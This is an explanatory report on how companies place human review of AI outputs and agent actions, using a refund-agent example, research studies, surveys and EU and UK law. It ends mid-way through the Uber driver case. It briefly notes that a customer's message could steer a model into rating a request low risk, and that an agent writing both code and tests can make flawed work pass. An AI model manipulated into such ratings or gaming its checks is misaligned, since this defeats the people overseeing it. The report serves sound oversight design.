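# Who decides where people check AI output in company workflows

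## What a human checkpoint consists of

Many companies now use AI systems to draft letters, decide routine cases and take actions in other software, and often have a person check part of this work before it takes effect. A human checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person must, or can, decide what happens to an AI output or action. For example, a claims handler might sign off an AI-written assessment, or a programmer might allow an AI system to delete a file. People in the field usually call this arrangement "human in the loop".

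Few companies can check everything, so someone has to decide which outputs or steps get a checkpoint and when in the process it comes. The vendor that built the AI system makes part of that choice. Much of the rest falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, where product managers, internal tooling teams or the users themselves may decide. Lawmakers also set requirements for some kinds of decision.

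For example, an online shop might use an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions, to handle complaints sent by email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, checks the case against the returns policy and drafts a refund. It pays refunds of up to $200 on its own and holds larger ones for a member of the support team. The shop's policy document covers this in one sentence: "A human reviews all refunds over $200."

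The shop is fictional, but the arrangement is common enough. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent. On the forum of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, a developer describes a planned agent that would pay refunds of up to about $200 without manual approval and pause after a run of errors (*What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*).

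### The choices behind one sentence

Under the policy sentence, a refund of more than $200 triggers the check. The sentence doesn't specify who carries out the check, what that person sees, how long they have, what they may do, what happens if they do nothing, or what the shop records. The law firm DLA Piper warns of projects in which a governance document keeps a person "in the loop" but the actual workflow gives that person little time or information. Any of these choices can weaken the check in a similar way while the policy sentence remains true.

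The trigger can be a risk rating instead of an amount. OpenAI suggests rating each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether the action is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then pause the agent. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, adds the circumstances of the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. A customer who asks for five $190 refunds in a week never reaches the shop's threshold, but a trigger that counted requests could stop the second or third. AWS also advises against relying on a language model that has read the customer's message to judge the request's risk, because text in the message could steer the model towards a "low risk" rating. Fixed rules should determine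 the final rating.

A reviewer can also approve a whole pattern of actions in advance. For example, a support team's screen might offer a box marked "always approve refunds for this product". Whoever ticks it has decided on every later refund for that product before any of those customers write in. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine operations if they are narrow, revocable and open to audit, but advises against approvals that cover every future operation of a given type.

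A checkpoint also includes a reviewer. The marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec contrasts a summer intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box with an expert with 20 years of experience who spends 45 minutes on an ambiguous decision. Both count as a human in the loop. At the shop, a review by either a temporary worker or a fraud specialist would satisfy the policy.

How much a reviewer can catch depends on what the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details. If the screen shows only "refund the damaged lamp", the reviewer won't notice that the agent has entered $2,400 for a lamp that cost $240. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS recommends showing reviewers a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment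 of the impact and the history of what the agent has done so far. A better screen does not guarantee better decisions, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps on people looking for its errors. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

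The time allowed for each review is the part of a checkpoint that most easily changes without anyone deciding to change it. An employee who reviews 80 refunds in an eight-hour shift has six minutes for each. If a holiday sale brings 480, the same employee has one minute for each, even though the policy hasn't changed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists a maximum workload per shift among the features of good oversight in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

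A reviewer's powers matter as much as their attention. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", an employee who finds a refund $15 too high must either pay it or make the customer start over. An "edit" button would let the employee correct the amount. But if the agent has begun to apply last year's returns policy, the employee needs the power to halt it, because rejecting or correcting the large refunds one by one doesn't stop it from paying the small ones. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back what it has done.

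Formal authority to override an algorithm may mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisors had the authority to override it, but according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

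Someone must also decide what happens to a refund request that nobody answers. AWS recommends passing it to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. Blocking a refund would annoy the customer, but if the shop instead paid automatically after 24 hours, large refunds would go through unread over a long weekend when no one is at work.

The last part of a checkpoint is the record. AWS suggests logging who reviewed the request, when the reviewer was notified and answered, what they decided and why. This detail is useful because a checkpoint can run without a person. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) built a prototype that pauses agents for human review, and ran three applications on it 50 times each. They had a script approve every request so that the runs could finish unattended, and the audit trail correctly listed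 the script as the reviewer. A log with only "approved" and a time would not have shown whether a person had reviewed the request.

### Before, during and after the action

The shop's checkpoint comes before the payment, which is only one of the places where a person can stand. The main types are:

- Approval: the agent stops before an action, and a person decides whether it goes ahead.
- Monitoring: the agent keeps working while a person watches and can step in.
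- Review afterwards: a person examines actions that the agent has already taken.
- Sampling: a person examines only a share of the work, chosen at random or by rule.
- Escalation: the agent handles ordinary cases and passes uncertain or unusual ones to a person.

A person is "in the loop" when the agent cannot proceed without their decision, and "on the loop" when the agent proceeds by itself while they supervise and can stop it.

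Companies mix these types. AWS sorts actions into three tiers. Using these tiers, the shop might pay refunds under $50 without notice, notify the support team when it pays those between $50 and $200, and hold anything larger for approval. The case for looser checks depends mostly on whether an action can be undone. If the shop refunds in store credit, an employee who reviews the day's refunds each evening can still cancel a wrong one. If it refunds by bank transfer, it may be unable to recover the money. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software releases, noting that once an action is irreversible, a later checkpoint "can only document the result".

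The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and calls for the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. Including negative outcomes matters at the shop because a wrongly refused customer gets a refund of $0, which falls below the $200 threshold. Unless someone samples the refusals, those errors surface only when customers complain again.

Escalation seems to need the least human review of the five, since people see only the hard cases, but it works only if those cases get flagged. The EDPS lists the assumption that they will be as a common mistake about oversight, because automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own abilities, and even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to hand over. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, advises companies in its guide *Human-in-the-loop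 patterns for AI agents in Jira* to define the triggers themselves, such as missing information or a change above a set size. Even then, an agent that mistakes a forged receipt for a genuine one won't flag the forgery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends that people also review a sample of the unflagged cases.

### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before AI agents. The best-known scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

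For a large refund at the shop, the agent completes the first two stages itself. It first collects the email, the photographs and the order record, then works out that the lamp arrived broken and the return window is still open. At the third stage, it recommends a $240 refund and a person decides. At the fourth, the agent sends the money once it has permission.

The reviewer acts at the third stage but depends on the first two. If the agent opened the wrong customer's order, its summary will still be coherent and its recommendation will follow from it, so the reviewer will approve a decision about the wrong lamp. Only a reviewer with the time and access to open the original email and order can check those earlier stages.

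Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale for the decision stage. At level 1 the machine gives no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts while ignoring the person. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. The shop's checkpoint stays at level 5 if it blocks unanswered refunds and moves to level 6 if it pays them after 24 hours.

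*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, reduces the scale to five levels. It mainly distinguishes a person who approves each action from a person who sets limits in advance, within which the machine may take reversible actions under supervision. It argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of the two is meant. The shop has both: a person approves each refund above $200, and for smaller refunds the human decision was setting the $200 limit. The paper also offers the untested hypothesis that at high volume, sampled audits of work within such limits will catch more than approval of every action.

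Schemes like this describe how work is divided better than they predict how it will turn out. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate automated systems, agree with critics that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex workplaces, and that predictions often don't match observations. The shop can't predict how many wrong refunds its reviewer will stop just from knowing that the checkpoint is at level 5.

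### Catch rate, override rate and throughput

To find that out, the shop needs measurements, and it can take several kinds. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects, out of all those that reach the checkpoint. The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, whether or not they were wrong. A throughput metric is a measure or target for how much work people finish per unit of time, here refunds reviewed per hour. The EDPS checklist lists error detection and override frequency as separate indicators, and the hypothetical figures below show why they should be kept separate.

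| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refunds among them | 32 | 150 | 32 |
| Refunds the reviewer changed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Changed refunds that were wrong | 29 | 27 | 6 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 91% | 18% | 19% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 3 | 123 | 26 |
| Refunds reviewed per hour | 40 | 120 | 40 |

All three shops have an override rate of 3%. Shop A has a very good agent and a careful reviewer. Shop B has a poor agent and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each refund and misses most of the errors. Shop C has a busy reviewer who makes 30 changes, 24 of which make correct refunds wrong. A manager who sees only overrides and throughput would conclude that shop B is doing best.

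The override rate equals the agent's error rate times the catch rate, plus the share of refunds that were right but got changed anyway. At shop A that is 3.2% × 91% + 0.1%, and at shop B it is 15% × 18% + 0.3%. Both come to 3%, and each shop observes only that total.

An override rate is a little more informative at the extremes than in between, where it can mean almost anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". A very high rate is also a bad sign, since the EDPS regards a system that needs frequent human correction as unfit for use.

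To tell the two shops apart, a company can plant known errors among the outputs awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers stop, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Suppose shop B plants 50 wrong refunds, ready to cancel any that get through, and its reviewer stops nine, a catch rate of 18%. If the same reviewer caught 27 genuine errors in the 1,000 refunds, there were probably about 150 to catch. This estimate is rough because only 50 cases were planted. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 31%, which would put the number of wrong refunds between about 90 and 270. Even 90 would be nearly three times the number at shop A.

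Planted errors have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches those mistakes. Reid and colleagues also describe a method that uses past cases. People with ample time and resources work out the right answer for each, and the company compares those answers with what reviewers caught under their normal workload.

Either way, the result covers only what reached the checkpoint. Shop A's 91% applies to refunds over $200. To learn how many refunds of $200 or less its agent wrongly pays or refuses, someone at the shop has to check a sample of those decisions.

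## Who sets checkpoints inside a company

At the online shop with the refund agent, a product manager wrote the policy "A human reviews all refunds over $200", but several other people affect what happens to a large refund in practice. If the shop bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor chose the default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. An administrator at the shop decides which settings the staff can change. An internal tooling team builds the review screen, an operations manager staffs the review queue, and a reviewer works through it.

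| | What they can change | What usually counts as doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The default threshold, the other triggers on offer, what the agent logs | New customers, renewals, usage |
| Administrator | Which settings are locked, who has access to what | Few security incidents, few support tickets |
| Product manager | The trigger, the rule for unanswered requests | Launch dates, share of cases the agent completes alone |
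| Tooling team | What the reviewer sees, which buttons they have | Features delivered, few outages |
| Operations manager | Who reviews, how long they have, how colleagues treat an override | Waiting times, cost per case |
| Reviewer | How closely to read, when to override, which standing approvals to give | Cases per hour, few complaints |

The last column is a generalisation, since companies differ and in a small firm one person may do four of these jobs. But most of these numbers would stay the same or improve, at least for a while, if the reviewer approved every refund without reading it. Waiting times would fall, and customers rarely complain about a refund that is too large.

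### The vendor and the administrator

The vendor makes the first choice, before it knows anything about the shop. Suppose its software holds every refund over $100 for review by default. The vendor picked that figure to suit a typical customer, and had a reason not to go much lower, since an agent that keeps stopping looks slow in a trial. The vendor also limits the shop's options. If the software can't trigger a check based on repeated requests, the shop has to write its own code to get one.

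Most companies start from a vendor's choices. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 3,500 businesses by phone between February and May 2025. Among those using AI to process or generate text, 71% had bought external or ready-to-use systems, and 14% had developed or adapted their own. Among the 59 firms using AI agents, 65% had bought them. Some purchased systems have built-in checkpoints. In follow-up interviews, construction firms and others using AI-powered machinery said most of it had settings that required a person to authorise what it was used for.

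Defaults last partly because people don't change them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. One used "agentic mode" because it was the default and said they had barely touched the configuration. Another kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Within whatever policy their employers had, only the second developer had deliberately chosen where the agent should stop.

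The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The researchers wanted a wider mix, but confidentiality agreements and competition made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. They also sought out heavy users at well-resourced firms. These users probably know their settings better than most people, so keeping the default settings may well be more common among other users.

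An administrator can turn a default into a rule by locking it. If the shop's administrator locks the threshold at $100, the product manager has to ask before raising it, and a reviewer can't raise it on a busy Friday afternoon. A lock can also prevent a stricter check. A reviewer who notices a wave of forged receipts at 6 p.m. may want to hold every refund until morning, but can't if only the administrator can change that setting and has gone home.

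Controls on AI agents help only if someone knows which agents are running and what they may do. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions.

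### The product manager and the tooling team

The product manager has to turn a general wish for oversight into a specific threshold, such as the refund amount above which a person checks the AI's decision. Suppose 240 refunds a day exceed $100 and 80 exceed $200. At six minutes per review, a $100 threshold needs three full-time reviewers and a $200 threshold needs one. If the budget covers only one reviewer, the threshold becomes $200, regardless of the risk in refunds between $100 and $200. The policy document will probably record the threshold but not the budget behind it. The product manager has less freedom to set a threshold by budget where the law requires human review of a decision.

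The product manager may not make the final decision either. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, studied how a software company built a customer-support chatbot. They coded themes from retrospective diaries by two of the project's engineers and from interviews with eight AI practitioners in industry and academia. They found that people negotiated who had authority to decide, often beyond their formal roles, depending on their expertise, their confidence in the system's output and the task. Requirements also kept changing as technical, product and compliance staff negotiated them.

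For example, an AI engineer on the chatbot project translated the business's needs into a specification, while management set priorities and support staff supplied knowledge of customers' problems. The first prototype drew its answers from the product manuals, which often differed from how support staff solved those problems. The team redesigned the system and added a web page that let support staff change what the chatbot did. They could update topics, specify which details it had to collect and log questions it had failed to resolve.

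This is thin evidence for a general claim, since it comes from one project and eight people from the researchers' own networks, all describing their own work. Suksakul and colleagues summarise the finding about authority without quoting a participant or describing a particular dispute. The finding is a reason to treat the table above as a starting point, but it doesn't show how often a tooling team or a compliance officer overrules a product manager.

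The tooling team's power is less visible. The team can keep the $200 threshold and still change what the reviewer can catch, for example by leaving the original order off the screen. People downstream may not know what the team chose. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up. The developer had to ask that team to integrate the agent, and believed it had also chosen the underlying model. The developer described getting only "the end-user impact of having the agent working".

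People who use an AI system at work sometimes know what it is missing. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems in their jobs. Two bank branch managers described loan applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the automated underwriting system had missed this context, but they had little ability to add it or change the result. A radiologist wanted the software that flags abnormalities on scans to warn users when image quality might limit its performance. The radiologist also complained that experts and trainees got identical explanations, although an expert needs a quick signal and a trainee needs the reasoning.

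### The operations manager

The shop's operations manager decides who reviews the refunds and what other work that person has that day. If the reviewer is ill, the manager can let refunds wait, move someone from the phones or ask a colleague to clear the queue before lunch. All three options follow the policy, but they lead to quite different checks.

Managers also influence what a team regards as normal. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, which depends more on conventions that colleagues develop and expect one another to follow. Herrmann therefore wants companies to keep "the organization in the loop" as well as the individual, by designing the roles, communication and teamwork around the AI as well as its screen. At the shop, a new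 reviewer might learn from a colleague that anything under $300 with a photograph is fine, even though no manager set that threshold.

In some workplaces, disagreeing with the system takes more effort than agreeing with it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point for hiring decisions, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. If only those who disagree have to explain themselves, a tired reviewer has an incentive to agree, though the rule may still be sensible because bad overrides also do harm.

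Pressure from above doesn't always have a lasting effect. A crew member at a multinational chain described an AI scheduling system that assigned staff to workstations. When someone came in to check that staff were following it, they complied for a while, then went back to their own arrangement. Reviewers whose manager wants them to slow down might also comply only for a while.

### The reviewer and the user

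The reviewer has the least formal power over the checkpoint but the most control over any one decision. At the shop, the reviewer can open the original email or skip it, and may be able to give standing approvals. In software development, the same person often gives the agent its task, sets its limits and reviews the result. Many coding agents also let that person reduce or turn off requests for permission. Studying developers is therefore a useful way to see what people do when they can place their own checks.

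Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight among their 17 developers:

- A priori control: before giving the agent a task, the developer adjusts its settings, forbids certain actions or writes standing instructions.
- Co-planning: the developer and the agent draft a plan together, often breaking a large task into small ones.
- Real-time monitoring: the developer watches the agent work and interrupts it if it goes wrong.
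- Post hoc review: the developer inspects, tests and corrects the finished work.

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the categories partly reflect their questions, and the amount of effort in each is more informative. Participants talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Interrupting also seemed to achieve little. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

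How strictly participants reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code for larger systems, because colleagues would rely on that participant to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This is a sensible way to use limited attention as long as the prototype stays a prototype. If a colleague later builds a product on it, everyone may have forgotten that its author never read the code.

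Reviewing finished work was also tiring. Developers had a lot of code to review, and it was harder to understand because they hadn't written it. After asking the agent to fix one mistake, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. They had developed four shortcuts for reviewing.

The first approach was to judge the agent's plan and assume the work followed it. One developer looked at the plan, commented on anything that seemed wrong and ignored what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it misses any step where the agent departs from its plan.

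Another was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One participant thought developers could stop reading the code altogether if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. That condition is hard to meet, because an agent that writes both the code and the test can build the same misunderstanding of a requirement into both, and the test will still pass.

Developers also skimmed file names, summaries or the agent's stated reasons, looking for anything odd. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, then checked the diagram for missing parts. This can reveal a gap in the design if the agent drew the diagram correctly.

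Developers tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar work, where they were least able to judge its output. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

Each shortcut moves the checkpoint. For example, a developer who reads only the plan has moved the check from the code to the plan, even if company policy still requires a person to review all code. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given the volume of code. But they didn't measure how many errors each shortcut let through, so the interviews can't show which ones a company should accept.

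### How common checks are

Surveys suggest that most companies using AI have someone check at least some of its output. DSIT's interviewers asked 700 UK businesses that used AI how much human input or checking they applied. The answers were:

| Human input or checking | Share of AI-using businesses |
|---|---|
| Significant | 67% |
| Some | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies | 1% |
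| Don't know | 3% |

The first two rows add up to the 84% that DSIT reports as having at least some checking. Each business decided for itself what "significant" meant. The respondent was usually the person responsible for technology, who may not know how all staff work, and the survey couldn't capture AI that staff used without telling anyone. Only 7% of these businesses used AI agents in early 2025, so most answers probably concern people reading drafts.

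According to the 100 follow-up interviews, which also included firms that didn't use AI, whoever used the AI was usually responsible for checking its output. At one firm, for instance, the person who generated a blog post with ChatGPT had to know the subject well enough to proofread it. Only a few businesses had a specific procedure for checking, usually a checklist.

Managers at large companies gave less reassuring answers. Pogorelec reports that, for each of the five types of AI in the Vanson Bourne survey, more than half said the systems their teams used could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, and 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. These figures and the British ones can both be true, since the companies in this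 survey were much larger and answered more recently, and a firm can check some outputs thoroughly while its staff accept others unchecked.

The technology publication VentureBeat surveys companies on whether they let AI agents change live software based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of companies that already allow some such changes or are building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Both figures exclude companies that don't use autonomous agents. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were building towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

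VentureBeat's samples were small. It had 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents, and 108 in July, according to the consultancy Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). The two surveys sampled different groups of self-selected readers and panel members. The August group had more people with the final say over AI purchases, although Plumb notes that the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%.

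VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a figure of two-thirds from an earlier round of 157 companies, though this may be a share of a different group. The figure then rose to 75% and fell to 56%, all within a few months, which could reflect changes in who answered as much as changes in what companies do. The safest conclusion is that a substantial minority of these companies already let agents change live software without review, and that many others have no plans to do so.

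Companies have practical reasons to hesitate. Of the August respondents whose companies test AI before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year, an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

### Who is blamed when a check fails

Customers and investigators usually turn first to the last person involved in a decision. A banker told Lee and colleagues that an automated system approved or denied loans, but customers asked the banker why they had been turned down. Another loan officer had seen two friends in very similar situations apply and only one succeed, and could only apologize. The researchers call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain answerable for decisions after some or all of the power to make them has moved to an AI system. They found that companies often introduced a system to improve productivity or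 coordination, and that the worker's role around it took shape only after deployment.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes accidents in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

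On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, serving as a human monitoring checkpoint.

Uber had changed that checkpoint about five months earlier, in autumn 2017, when it cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Previously, one person had sat behind the wheel while the other recorded events on a computer. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was in control, and had programmed that system to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

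In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a mobile phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and failing to address their growing complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber rarely used the recordings from inside its cars to check whether operators were paying attention. The board concluded that removing the second operator had made this weak supervision worse.

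In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator had duties too, so the crash isn't a pure example of a moral crumple zone. Uber paid the operator to watch the road, and the safety board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The banker who couldn't change a loan decision had no comparable power. If an employer's flaws excused every lapse, nobody could rely on a human check.

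The reply doesn't clear Uber, though. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and a company that relies on their attention has to plan for that. Uber had removed the second operator and seldom checked on the remaining one. The operator was guilty and the company's design was also poor, so the legal outcome is lopsided because only the operator was convicted.

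The same distinction would matter at the shop if its reviewer approved a $2,400 refund for a $240 lamp. If the screen showed both figures and the reviewer had six minutes, the reviewer is mostly at fault. If the screen showed only "refund the damaged lamp", the tooling team is more at fault. If the reviewer had one minute because the operations manager hadn't added staff for the holiday sale, the manager is more at fault. If the log records only the reviewer's name, the reviewer will appear responsible in all three cases.

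### What researchers have yet to observe

Few researchers have observed anyone deciding where a checkpoint should go. Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to people who use agents, and Lee and colleagues spoke to people who work with systems someone else chose. Suksakul and colleagues come closest. They analysed diaries by engineers who helped build a chatbot, but the engineers wrote them in retrospect, and the published account doesn't follow any single checkpoint from proposal to use. The surveys count checks but don't record who put them there.

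It is therefore unclear how a company usually arrives at a figure like $200. The product manager may have compared the cost of errors with the cost of review, kept close to the vendor's default, or worked backwards from the number of reviewers the company employed. To find out, a researcher would need to sit in on the discussion, note which figures people had and who objected, and return a few months later to see whether the threshold had changed. Some companies could reconstruct part of this from old tickets and settings logs, but outsiders rarely see those records.

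## What the law requires and what it leaves to designers

No law sets the shop's $200 threshold. Laws on human review mostly concern decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, such as whether a person gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. Some of these laws order a company to involve a person. Others let software decide alone but attach extra conditions when it does. The main rules in December 2026 are:

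| Rule | Who must act | Where a person comes in | How good the check must be | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Vendor and deployer | While a high-risk system is in use | Effective, by competent people with authority | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision | Before a significant decision, or afterwards on request | More than symbolic | In force since 2018 |
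| UK data protection law | Whoever makes the decision | Before a significant decision, or afterwards on request | "Meaningful" | Current test in force since February 2026 |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers | Before software's advice leads to a refusal of care | Licensed professional who considers the patient's own case | In force since January 2025 |
| California's automated decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Before a significant decision, or on appeal | Reviewer understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

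### The EU AI Act

The AI Act splits the design of a checkpoint between the "provider", roughly the vendor, and the deployer. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Refunds aren't on the list, so these duties wouldn't apply to the shop.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify ones for the deployer to carry out.

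The provider must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. This is a modest requirement, because reviewers can know about the bias and still give in to it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer can organise its own resources as it chooses when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

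Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system. The vendor has to give loan officers a way to override the score, and the bank has to choose officers who are competent to use it. If the bank allows them 90 seconds per application, it doesn't break any numerical limit, so a regulator would have to argue that 90 seconds isn't "necessary support" or that oversight at that speed isn't effective. The vendor could require ten minutes per application in its instructions, which the bank would have to follow, but that would make its product look expensive next to a competitor's.

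Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

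A private bank could therefore buy a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without either article applying, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it. The amended Act already requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that could make words like "effectively" more precise. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development.

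### Decisions by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more widely than the AI Act because it isn't limited to a list of high-risk systems. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

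The law leaves an organisation two places to put a reviewer. If someone takes a real part in a decision before it is made, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, someone must be available afterwards to review the decision for people who object. Few people may object, so the second arrangement can be much cheaper, but errors affecting those who don't object remain uncorrected.

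Courts have had to work out how much human involvement is enough. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind this, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

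The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank usually wouldn't be able to. A vendor therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by leaving the last step to its customer.

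The SCHUFA test concerns how much the outcome depends on the machine, not how well anyone checks the machine's output. Shops A and B had the same override rate but very different catch rates, so a court that looked only at how often the final decision followed the machine would see no difference between them.

### The Uber drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what the reviewers had done in a case where Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software flagged the drivers using dozens of rules, and Uber argued that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, those employees had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

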